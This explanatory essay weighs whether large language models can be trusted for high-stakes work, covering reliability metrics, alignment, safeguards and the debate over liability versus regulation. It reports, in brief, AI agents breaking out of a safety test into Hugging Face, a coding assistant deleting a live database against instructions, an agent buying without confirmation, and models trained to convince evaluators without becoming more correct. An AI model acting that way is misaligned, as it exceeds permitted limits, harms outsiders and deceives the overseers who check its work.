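# Can large language models be trusted with high stakes, and what safeguards does developing them safely require?

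## What trusting a language model means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including computer code, using patterns it has learned from a very large body of existing text. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop them. People use these models to write software and answer medical questions, and increasingly to act for them by sending messages, changing files and spending money. People disagree widely about whether anyone should rely on a language model where a mistake would have serious consequences, and about what developers must do to build more powerful models safely.

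Two separate worries contribute to that disagreement. A model might get its task wrong, or it might do something nobody asked for, possibly with great skill. Similarly, checking an accountant's arithmetic helps if the accountant is honest but bad at sums, but not if the accountant is skilled and dishonest.

### How developers make a model, and then an agent

Developers train a language model's behaviour rather than writing it as a set of rules. They start with a neural network, a large mathematical function built from connected units, whose output depends on numbers called weights that set the strength of each connection. At first the output is noise. In pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. This step is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. According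 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the process takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts and programming languages, along with many falsehoods from the text. Its training favoured likely continuations, whether or not they were true or useful.

Further training, or post-training, is meant to fix that. Developers first train the base model on examples of the kind of answer they want. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more common. The scores can come from people's judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain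 of thought", before they answer. Much of the recent progress has come from these later stages and from extra computation when the model is used, and less than before from increasing model size.

A score is always a stand-in for what the developer wants. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Developers also cannot find such flaws just by inspecting the model, because they often cannot explain why it behaves as it does or predict the ways it will fail.

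On its own, the model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add ordinary software, known as scaffolding, that treats some of its output as commands. If the output requests a web search or a database query, for example, the scaffolding runs it and adds the result to the model's next input, and this repeats until the task is over. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as an AI that can plan, carry out tasks of many steps and affect its surroundings with little or no human oversight. With so little oversight, an agent may send a mistaken payment before anyone checks it, whereas a false statement in a chat window has no effect until someone believes it.

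### Capability, reliability and alignment

Capability is what a model can do at its best. A model that solves a hard problem on one try in twenty has shown some capability, but few people would want to depend on it.

Reliability is how consistently and predictably a model does what it can do, across repeated tries and ordinary changes in conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) base their account of it on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have had to think about failure for decades. They ask whether an agent gives the same result when run again, whether it copes with a reworded instruction or a tool that times out, whether its stated confidence tracks its success, and how bad its failures are.

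Their measure of consistency is very different from a measure of capability. An agent attempts each task many times, and its share of successes, *p*, gives a score of (2*p* − 1)², which is then averaged over tasks. The score is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time on each task, and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of a company's invoices correctly. One gets every domestic invoice right and every foreign one wrong, so it scores 1, and the company can send the foreign ones to a clerk. The other has an 80% chance of getting any given invoice right, so it scores 0.36, and the company doesn't know which invoices to check.

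Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Having an aim can simply mean that the model's behaviour steers towards some outcome, and need not imply an inner life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old spot. It could still find its way around, but it had never learned to aim for the coin.

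The word "alignment" is also used more loosely. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) found three uses in the research literature: doing assigned tasks reliably, avoiding bad effects on society, and not working towards harmful ends that could put a very capable system beyond human control. Under the task-based use, a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact) counts as misalignment, which blurs the difference between a mistake and a wrong aim. Jha and colleagues separate harms caused by incompetence from harms caused by misdirected competence. The distinction matters for trust because the remedies differ and can conflict. As they point out, a model that hallucinates less is more competent, so someone who fears competent systems with the wrong aims may not welcome the improvement without other precautions.

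An agent that pays invoices makes the differences concrete. Suppose it can read a company's email, look up purchase orders and send money.

- Capability without reliability or alignment: on a good run the agent untangles an invoice in three currencies with a partial refund. On another run it pays the same invoice twice. And because its training rewarded an empty queue, it also settles bills that the company is disputing.
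- Reliability without capability or alignment: the agent can manage only plain one-page bills. It processes them the same way every time, and every time it pays the disputed ones along with the rest.
- Alignment without capability or reliability: everything the agent does is directed at paying what the company owes and no more. But it cannot read tables in scanned documents, and now and then, without warning, it misplaces a decimal point.

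An agent that was capable and reliable but misaligned would arguably be worse than any of these, because it would do the wrong thing skilfully and consistently, and so cause more harm.

This distinction is harder to draw in practice, because a disputed bill looks the same in the ledger whether the agent paid it by mistake or to clear the queue. Real incidents have the same ambiguity. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation. They present both as failures of reliability, and they may well be right, but the facts alone don't show whether the agent lost track of a rule or its training had made finishing the job outweigh the rule.

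### When trust is justified

In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined trust as "accepted dependence" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. By this definition, a company that lets an agent pay its bills trusts it, whether or not that is wise. They called a system dependable if its service "can justifiably be trusted" or, more practically, if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Someone therefore has to decide what frequency and severity are acceptable, preferably before seeing the results.

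A language model is trustworthy in this sense if people are justified in relying on it for a stated use. An invoice agent may be trustworthy for drafting payments that a clerk approves, but not for sending payments without approval. Justified reliance requires evidence as well as good performance, so even a model that would never fail is not yet trustworthy if nobody has good grounds to believe that it won't.

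The best-known official list of what to look for comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, a trustworthy AI system has seven characteristics:

- validity and reliability: it meets the needs of its intended use, and goes on doing so;
- safety: it does not put people, property or the environment in danger;
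- security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events;
- accountability and transparency: people can find out about the system and its outputs, and seek redress when it does harm;
- explainability and interpretability: people can learn how it reached a result and what the result means;
- privacy: it protects personal information and people's control over it;
- fairness: those responsible for it keep harmful bias in check.

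NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. Improving one characteristic can weaken another, so the right balance depends on how the system is used. The list does not include alignment by name, which makes the framework a better guide to errors than to unintended aims. The closest it comes is its advice, under safety, to keep the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function.

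### What makes a use high-stakes

A deployment is high-stakes if a single failure can cause severe or irreversible harm. Its risk depends on how likely each use is to fail, how severe the harm would be, whether it could be undone, and how many uses there are.

Engineers commonly multiply probability by severity to estimate risk. Rabanser and colleagues calculate their safety score this way but leave it out of their overall average. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have a respectable average, but nobody should deploy it. Reversibility should be considered separately because it determines whether people can repair the damage. A bank can sometimes recall a payment, but no one can restore a deleted database that has no backup or revive a patient killed by a wrong dose.

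The number of uses is where intuition tends to fail. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses, which sounds superb, and people use it a million times a day:

1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 failure a day, on average.

If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, and only about one week in 1,100 would have none. One failure a day is trivial if it means a misspelt supplier name, but a scandal if it means a death. For comparison, the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Flight hours and uses of a model are different units, but a failure rate of one in a billion uses would reduce the example to one failure in about a thousand days.

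Assuming that failures are independent is also optimistic, because copies of one model share its flaws. An unusual input that reaches many copies at once can make many of them fail together, even if the long-run average failure rate looks acceptable.

The deployer controls some of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control of an AI system: how critical the surrounding systems are, how the AI can affect the world, and what it has permission to do. The same features matter for ordinary mistakes. For example, a £500 limit on each payment makes the invoice agent's worst single error much smaller, even though the agent is just as error-prone.

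### Three kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is a measure outside the model's ordinary training that lowers the chance or the size of harm.

Evaluation means testing a model for abilities, errors or unwanted behaviour, before or after release. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, British government researchers have studied more than 30 frontier systems in areas that include hacking, chemistry and biology. Testing can itself do harm. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face during safety tests in July 2026.

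Access restriction means limiting who may use a model or which requests it will serve. For example, a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter out requests for help with weapons before they reach the model. A developer that releases the weights largely loses this option, because anyone can download, run and modify the model.

Monitoring means watching what a model does while it is in use, so that people can stop or investigate harmful actions. Developers do this by checking an agent's actions and reading its chain of thought. The AI Security Institute judges that current oversight techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on properties, such as reasoning in readable text, that later systems may lack.

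### Five positions, two questions

Views on how far to trust language models, and what to demand of their developers, fall roughly into five groups.

- Markets and liability are enough: customers and courts will punish companies whose AI does damage, so special restrictions would mostly delay the benefits. On pace at least, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is on this side, having argued against a slowdown in September 2026, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relayed.
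- Language models are unreliable by design: their errors follow from how they work, and more training of the same sort will not make them fit for critical tasks.
- AI is a normal technology: it will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and institutions can manage its risks along the way.
- Layered safeguards and a slower pace are needed: no single measure is dependable, so developers should combine several and give them time to catch up, a case that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in a September 2026 essay which Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises.
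- No existing safeguard is enough: nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than people, so nobody should build one yet.

These positions answer two different questions, which is one reason the people who hold them so often fail to address each other's arguments. The claim that models are unreliable by design is about errors, and a long record of accurate work would be strong evidence against it. That record would be only weak evidence against the view that no safeguard is enough, because that view is about unintended aims, and a system with the wrong aims could do accurate work for years. The other three positions are mainly about what to do, and each has to work for both errors and unintended aims. Someone can consistently think that today's models are good enough to pay invoices and that nobody should yet build far more capable ones.

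## The view that markets and liability are enough

People who hold this view generally agree that AI should be safe, but they think companies already have good reasons to make it so and that special rules would add little. In September 2026 they were mostly responding to Dario Amodei, who had just urged the leading developers to slow down together under outside supervision. The best known that month were the heads of Nvidia and Meta, a former White House adviser and the US president, and their reasons differed widely.

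### In their own words

Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train and run the largest models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September that the industry needed no new laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). "The market forces are already there," he said (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Huang argued that a company that doubts its product should pause and fix it, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He also called the choice between speed and safety "a false choice" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

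A week later, speaking to the journalist Ezra Klein, Huang took a harder line. If laboratories had no way to contain their experiments, he said, then "we have to shut the labs down". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) reports that he also warned of civil and even criminal liability, and said of existing laws, "Apply it." In October he added that Nvidia would stop supplying a customer that was building unsafe AI. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers* that he qualified this by calling the case hypothetical, saying he would talk to the customer first, and describing the current level of worry as unwarranted.

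Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, put more weight on customers. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote on 15 September, and so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). He also said that developers face "significant liability" and that each can take whatever time it needs. His example was Meta's agent, Muse, which the company held back for several months to improve its safety and security. Later that month, he told NBC News that there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*).

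David Sacks advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers. He had no objection to Anthropic and OpenAI slowing down as long as they asked for nothing in return. He told them that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks also told them to stop seeking an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. Sacks also doubted the independence of METR, the evaluation organisation that Amodei had suggested as an outside check.

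President Donald Trump rejected the worry about AI's dangers. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that the United States should keep its lead over China. He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026) reports that he also blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". The next day he telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a panel discussion, and called the dangers a "hoax". According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), Trump also described attempts to slow AI as politically motivated or a Chinese scheme. Huang was more careful on stage, and praised the courage of a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in protest.

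Together these statements make an argument with four premises:

1. Companies that sell unsafe AI lose customers.
2. Courts make developers pay for the harm they cause.
3. The work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful.
4. Rules imposed in advance protect established companies from newcomers, and help rivals abroad.

If customers, courts and the pursuit of a better product all push towards safety, developers have reason enough to be careful. The claim about incumbents and rivals supports a weaker argument, that markets and courts could work badly and still work better than regulators. Trump's "hoax" claim doesn't really belong here, because if the dangers were imaginary, nobody would need customers or courts to guard against them. As a blanket claim, it is also hard to reconcile with the events of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face.

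### What customers notice

Customers are good at punishing mistakes they can see. A company whose invoice agent pays the same bill twice will complain and then buy a different agent. This pushes vendors to make their agents more reliable, even without a regulator.

This view gets weaker as failures get rarer. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 tasks a month for a typical customer. One makes a disastrous error once in 100,000 tasks and the other once in a million. Over a year, about 89% of customers using the worse agent will see no disaster, compared with about 99% of those using the better one, so most customers couldn't learn of the tenfold difference in safety from their own experience. News reports and independent tests can pool the experience of many customers, which helps with errors that somebody notices and publishes, but they help less with a model that has the wrong aims and still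 does good work.

Zuckerberg's point about misaligned agents is also limited, because people want agents that are aligned with *them*. Someone running a fraud wants an obedient agent as much as an honest shopkeeper does, and the victims have no say in the purchase. Economists call harm that falls on people outside a sale an external cost, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a commercial reason to count it. Hugging Face suffered this kind of harm in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into it. OpenAI had not shipped the agents, so it had no dissatisfied buyer to lose, and the advice not to ship an unsafe product would not have helped. Huang's answer for that case is that testers must isolate their agents properly, but customers have no obvious way to check whether they do.

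Competition can also discourage caution. Klein asked Huang about a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, Huang rejected the premise and said that nobody was forcing the laboratories to release untested products. Karpf, who is also critical of Amodei's plan, thinks an unregulated race for market share and investors' money is likely to produce the worst outcomes.

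Huang is right that a company can wait, as Meta did when it delayed Muse. The employees describe what a company loses by waiting. A developer that delays alone bears the full loss of customers and investment, while the benefit of a safer product goes partly to strangers. A single delay of a few months, reported by Meta itself, doesn't show whether developers would wait if they stood to lose much more.

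### What courts can collect

Liability is supposed to protect the people whom the market leaves out. A bystander who never bought anything can still sue, so a developer that expects to pay for bystanders' injuries has a reason to prevent them. In principle, nobody has to tell the developer which precautions to take, because it will choose any that cost less than the harm they prevent.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, describes the main flaw in this view. A court can't collect more than the defendant has, so someone who could cause more harm than they can pay for will ignore the excess.

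Take a developer worth $50 billion whose model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm.

Expected harm: 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million a year.

Expected liability: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year.

The developer has only a tenth of the incentive it should have. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth up to $250 million a year to society but would save the developer only $25 million in expected liability. If the precaution costs $100 million, a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it, and the public will face an extra $250 million in expected harm each year.

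The legal rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so taking the precaution removes its whole $50 million of expected liability instead of half. Assuming that a court demands every precaution worth its cost, the developer would choose as follows:

| Yearly cost of the precaution | Worth it for society? | Taken under strict liability? | Taken under negligence? |
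|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $40 million | Yes | No | Yes |
| $100 million | Yes | No | No |
| $300 million | No | No | No |

Negligence liability works better in the middle of this range, but only if judges can tell what reasonable care requires for a technology that its developers can't fully explain.

The problem grows with the size of the harm relative to the size of the firm. It hardly matters for a wealthy company and an ordinary accident. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of state attorneys general that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers. The Express Tribune reports that the deal would also introduce a daily usage limit for teenagers. The settlement is good evidence that the law can take a very large sum from a technology company and change its product,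 but the money comes after the alleged harm. Compensation years later is tolerable for many injuries, but it is no use against a harm too large for anyone to pay for.

Defenders of liability can reply that insurance fills the gap. An insurer can pay more than the developer owns, and can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. But as Shavell noted, people who can't pay for the harm they might cause also have less reason to insure against it. In the example, fairly priced full cover would cost the developer $500 million a year and relieve it of only $50 million in expected liability. Few boards would buy it unless a law required them to, and such a law would itself be a substantial imposed safeguard. Insurers may also be reluctant to sell it, because copies of one model share its flaws and thousands of claims could arrive in the same week.

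Reputation is a better reply for harms of moderate size. A scandal can drive away a company's customers long before any court rules, even where victims would struggle to prove who hurt them. But the loss still comes out of the same $50 billion that would pay damages, and a company can't lose more than everything it has.

Criminal liability, which Huang mentions, is probably the most promising answer to Shavell, because a company's lack of money does not weaken the threat of prison. But prosecutors would have to prove that particular people were at fault, which is hard when a model does something that nobody intended.

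### Taking a developer to court

Liability works only if the law covers the harms that AI developers cause, and plaintiffs have begun to test whether it does. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has denied liability.

The Hugging Face break-in raises the separate legal question of whether a developer is liable to outsiders for what its agents do during a test, before any sale. Unlike Raine, who was using OpenAI's product, Hugging Face was an outsider to the test. If the developer were not liable, that would seriously weaken the claim that existing law is enough.

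Even without a settled answer, OpenAI had reason in July to expect lawsuits over any serious harm, and the break-in still happened. Deterrence is meant to make accidents rarer, so one accident doesn't refute it, but this one suggests that the "incredible" liability Huang described had not made the company careful enough.

### Safety that sells and safety that costs

Huang and Zuckerberg have good reason to say that safety and usefulness overlap. An agent that follows instructions and makes few errors is both safer and easier to sell. Zuckerberg expects trust and reliability to become the capabilities that separate good AI products from bad ones. Dina reports that Nvidia is building a team to vet agents before customers deploy them, because it thinks a lack of trust limits the use of agents more than a lack of ability does. Nvidia would also sell more chips if agents were used more widely,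 which is a reason to check its advice but doesn't make the advice wrong.

Other safeguards cost money or make the product worse. A filter that blocks requests for help with hacking will sometimes turn away professionals who defend computer systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and monitoring "have significant costs". Huamani quotes him as saying that pacing would be worth the cost, which suggests he expects it to have one.

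Huang's own figures are also awkward for his argument. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verifying its designs and 20% into designing them, whereas most AI laboratories put 80% into capability. By his account, then, years of competing for customers have so far left the laboratories with roughly the opposite of the balance he recommends. He expects their balance to flip, and perhaps it will as agents take on work where errors are expensive.

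### Incumbents, China and early rules

The worry about incumbents is reasonable because an audit costs much the same for a large developer as for a small one. If it costs $20 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it, while one with $50 million spends 40%. The columnist Erick Erickson makes this argument in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an article that he says Anthropic's model Claude mostly wrote. He contrasts the fixed cost of audits with liability, which "scales with what a product does".

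Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. A startup worth $100 million that releases a dangerous model risks only $100 million, however much damage the model does. Liability therefore deters the richest developers most and a poor developer with a powerful model very little. This might please people who want more competition, but it shouldn't reassure people worried about catastrophe. Lawmakers can also spare small companies by applying rules only above a certain size, as some state AI laws do. Critics of regulation reply, with some justification, that established companies will help write the rules and staff the agencies.

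Sacks's alternative, a voluntary agreement without an antitrust exemption, is legally problematic because agreements among competitors to produce less are suspect under antitrust law. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust suit over an agreement to slow development, which the plaintiffs call self-serving. Each company can still slow down alone, but it would then bear the full burden of waiting, which is the situation the laboratories' employees were complaining about.

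A slowdown that bound only American companies would give Chinese developers time to catch up, and anyone who proposes one has to address that. Competition with China is a weaker argument against safeguards in general, because many of them, such as isolating agents properly during tests, need not take much time. Liability burdens American companies too, so anyone who rejects every burden because of that competition can't rely on the courts either. Rules can also apply to whatever companies sell in a market, wherever they are based. Constantin notes that the European Union will apply liability this way from 9 December 2026, when it begins treating standalone software as a product subject to strict liability.

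The best argument against early rules may be that no one understands the risks yet. Officials who write detailed requirements now could make companies spend heavily on the wrong precautions, and the requirements may be hard to remove later. Shavell gave this argument its standard form in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI fits both cases, because developers know the most about their models but could not come close to paying for the worst accidents.

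One option is to require developers to provide information before requiring particular precautions. The two sides disagree less about this than their speeches suggest. Huang told Klein that he supports third-party safety auditors. Zuckerberg says that Meta already uses outside reviewers, and wants "a larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators". Both therefore accept that a developer's own assurances are not enough. They disagree with Amodei about whether anyone should be able to force a developer to admit auditors.

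## The view that language models are unreliable by design

Both sides in the dispute over auditors assume that a careful developer could pass an honest audit, but some well-known computer scientists doubt that anyone can with a language model. They expect more data and training to make the model's errors rarer, but never rare enough for work in which a single error is a disaster.

Some people who hold this view are not very worried about AI having unintended aims. Yann LeCun, a 2018 Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that an AI takeover was science fiction. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he also opposed slowing AI down and said that, with proper safety standards, developing it is safer than building jet aircraft.

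### What its holders would use instead

LeCun's main complaint is that a language model acts without working out what its action will do. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul that any system that acts needs "the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions", since otherwise nobody can ensure that it acts safely. He wants to build on world models, which learn how their surroundings change and can compare the likely results of several actions before taking one. His version predicts a simplified description of the future and leaves out whatever is unpredictable. For example, someone who lets go of a pen balanced on a hand knows that it will fall but not which way, so the model should learn the fall and ignore the direction. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, LeCun calls this "the only way to build an agentic system that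 is reliable". He has a financial interest in this view because his company, AMI Labs, builds world models. It had raised over $1 billion by April, according to Brown University (2026), and Gamble's firm is one of its investors.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of language models, told the World Science Festival in May 2026 that these models build "an approximation of how people use words". He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines a neural network with software that follows explicit rules, such as a logic engine. *Rethinking A.I. Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025) quotes a passage in which Marcus accepts language models for coding, writing and brainstorming, where people stay directly involved, but says that "they have never been worthy of our trust".

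*In Large Language Models We Trust?*, a column in Communications of the ACM, argues that language models lack the known safe operating range that engineers rely on in other technology. Chip makers test how error rates rise with clock speed and warn buyers not to run a chip too fast. Nobody has found a comparable limit for language models, because no known restriction on the questions guarantees a true answer. The column instead recommends plain neural networks for quantities that change smoothly and stay within limits, as some weather variables do over a few days. It relies on a theorem that a big enough network can approximate any such quantity as closely as desired. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and training may not find it, so these networks need testing too.

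In *The Price of Intelligence*, published in ACM Queue, four Microsoft engineers, including Russinovich and Salem, write that hallucination is probably inherent in language models but call the problem "surmountable". They would keep using the models, with the precautions that organisations already take against mistakes by staff: vetting, monitoring, cross-checking and limits on access. Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented one of the references in their article, and they left it in with a label.

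### Errors that compound

The best-known argument for the stronger view is one that LeCun put on a slide for a seminar at New York University. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it can't be correct, and that these errors are independent. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

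(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 1,000 steps, it is practically zero. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes LeCun as saying this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right, but it assumes that every step has the same error rate, that the errors are independent, and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake (Miranda, 2026, *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*).

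The assumption about repair matters most. Suppose a checker catches and repairs 90% of errors and adds none of its own. The effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Longer chains need a better checker:

| Steps | No checking | 90% of errors repaired | 99.9% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99.9% |
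| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 90% |

A checker that catches a fixed share of errors therefore only delays the collapse in a chain's chance of success. In this example, catching nine errors in ten lets a chain run ten times as long with the same chance of success.

Miranda suggests another model, in which a chain that goes wrong can recover. If a step on the right track goes wrong with probability *e*, and a step on the wrong track returns with probability *r*, the chance of being on track settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, that is about 91%, even for very long chains. Miranda offers this as a hypothesis to test against real systems and hasn't yet reported a result. It seems a reasonable description of drafting a program, where the language model can go back and fix mistakes, but it describes sending payments poorly, because the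 money has already gone even if the agent notices its mistake at the next step.

Steps also differ in difficulty. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) cite measurements in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depended heavily on distant context, and they argue that the serious errors happen there. Concentrating the errors doesn't by itself make long answers more reliable. If a 100-token answer has one expected error, and all of that risk falls equally on nine key tokens, each of the nine has an 11% chance of being wrong. The whole answer is then right 35% of the time, slightly less often than if the risk were spread evenly over all 100 tokens. Reliability improves only if the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues expect that it does, but they are combining other people's results and acknowledge that nobody has measured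 all the quantities together.

Reliability can be worse if errors are not independent, because a model reads its own earlier mistakes as it writes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula in which each past error adds a little to the risk at every later step. If the addition is 1% of the past risk, an error rate that starts at 1% reaches 2.7% by the hundredth step. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has fitted the formula to a real model.

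*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports measurements from open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) with up to 32 billion weights. In the smallest model of one family, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported, compared with 1.71 times in a model with 8 billion weights. The title goes too far, though. On one set of factual questions, the largest model deteriorated faster than the smallest but was far more accurate throughout. Its rate of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start of an answer to 28% by the end, while the smallest model's rose from about 63% to 72%.

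Errors can also compound in LeCun's alternative, a world model that predicts one state after another, unless observations of what actually happened correct the predictions. Language-model agents already get some correction of this kind when they run code and read the error message.

### A theorem about unavoidable errors

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that every language model hallucinates on at least one possible subject. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that always finishes and gives an output for any input. They assume that each question has exactly one right answer, given by another computable function, and that the model learns about that function only from a finite number of examples. By their definition, a model hallucinates if it gets at least one question wrong at every stage of training.

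The proof uses a trick that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models down the side of a table, counting each stage of training separately, and list every possible question along the top. Then choose the right answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second about the second, and so on down the diagonal:

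| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Right answer | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list gets at least one answer wrong, however long the list is. A slightly longer construction makes each model wrong about infinitely many questions.

A model can make infinitely many errors and still make them very rarely. There are infinitely many questions too long for anyone to type in a lifetime, and a model that failed only on those would never give a user a wrong answer. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) contains a stronger version of the theorem, yet still concludes that errors can be made very rare.

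Xu and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions to the theorem. A model that declines to answer isn't hallucinating, and it may decline any number of questions, but the theorem applies once it answers a question from outside its training. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that can consult a database or run a calculator, because that model has information beyond its training examples. And it doesn't explain the errors that models make on problems they are well able to solve, even though these errors cause most of the trouble in practice.

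The theorem gives this position little support because it is so general. It applies to any program that learns only from examples, whatever its architecture, including world models, so it can't show that language models in particular are the wrong design. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models without outside aids can't make safety-critical decisions automatically. That may be good advice, but a proof that some error exists doesn't establish it, because someone deciding whether to rely on a machine needs to know how often it fails and on what.

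### How tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, gives a more useful account because it explains errors on ordinary questions. It begins with pretraining. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. This result doesn't depend on the model writing one word at a time, which counts against LeCun's diagnosis. It applies to base models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. But a system that used a stock of known answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

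Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues think it does too little of this because most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

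Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the question and to penalise mistakes accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*. Expanding both sides and cancelling the common term *pt* leaves *p* > *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the target.

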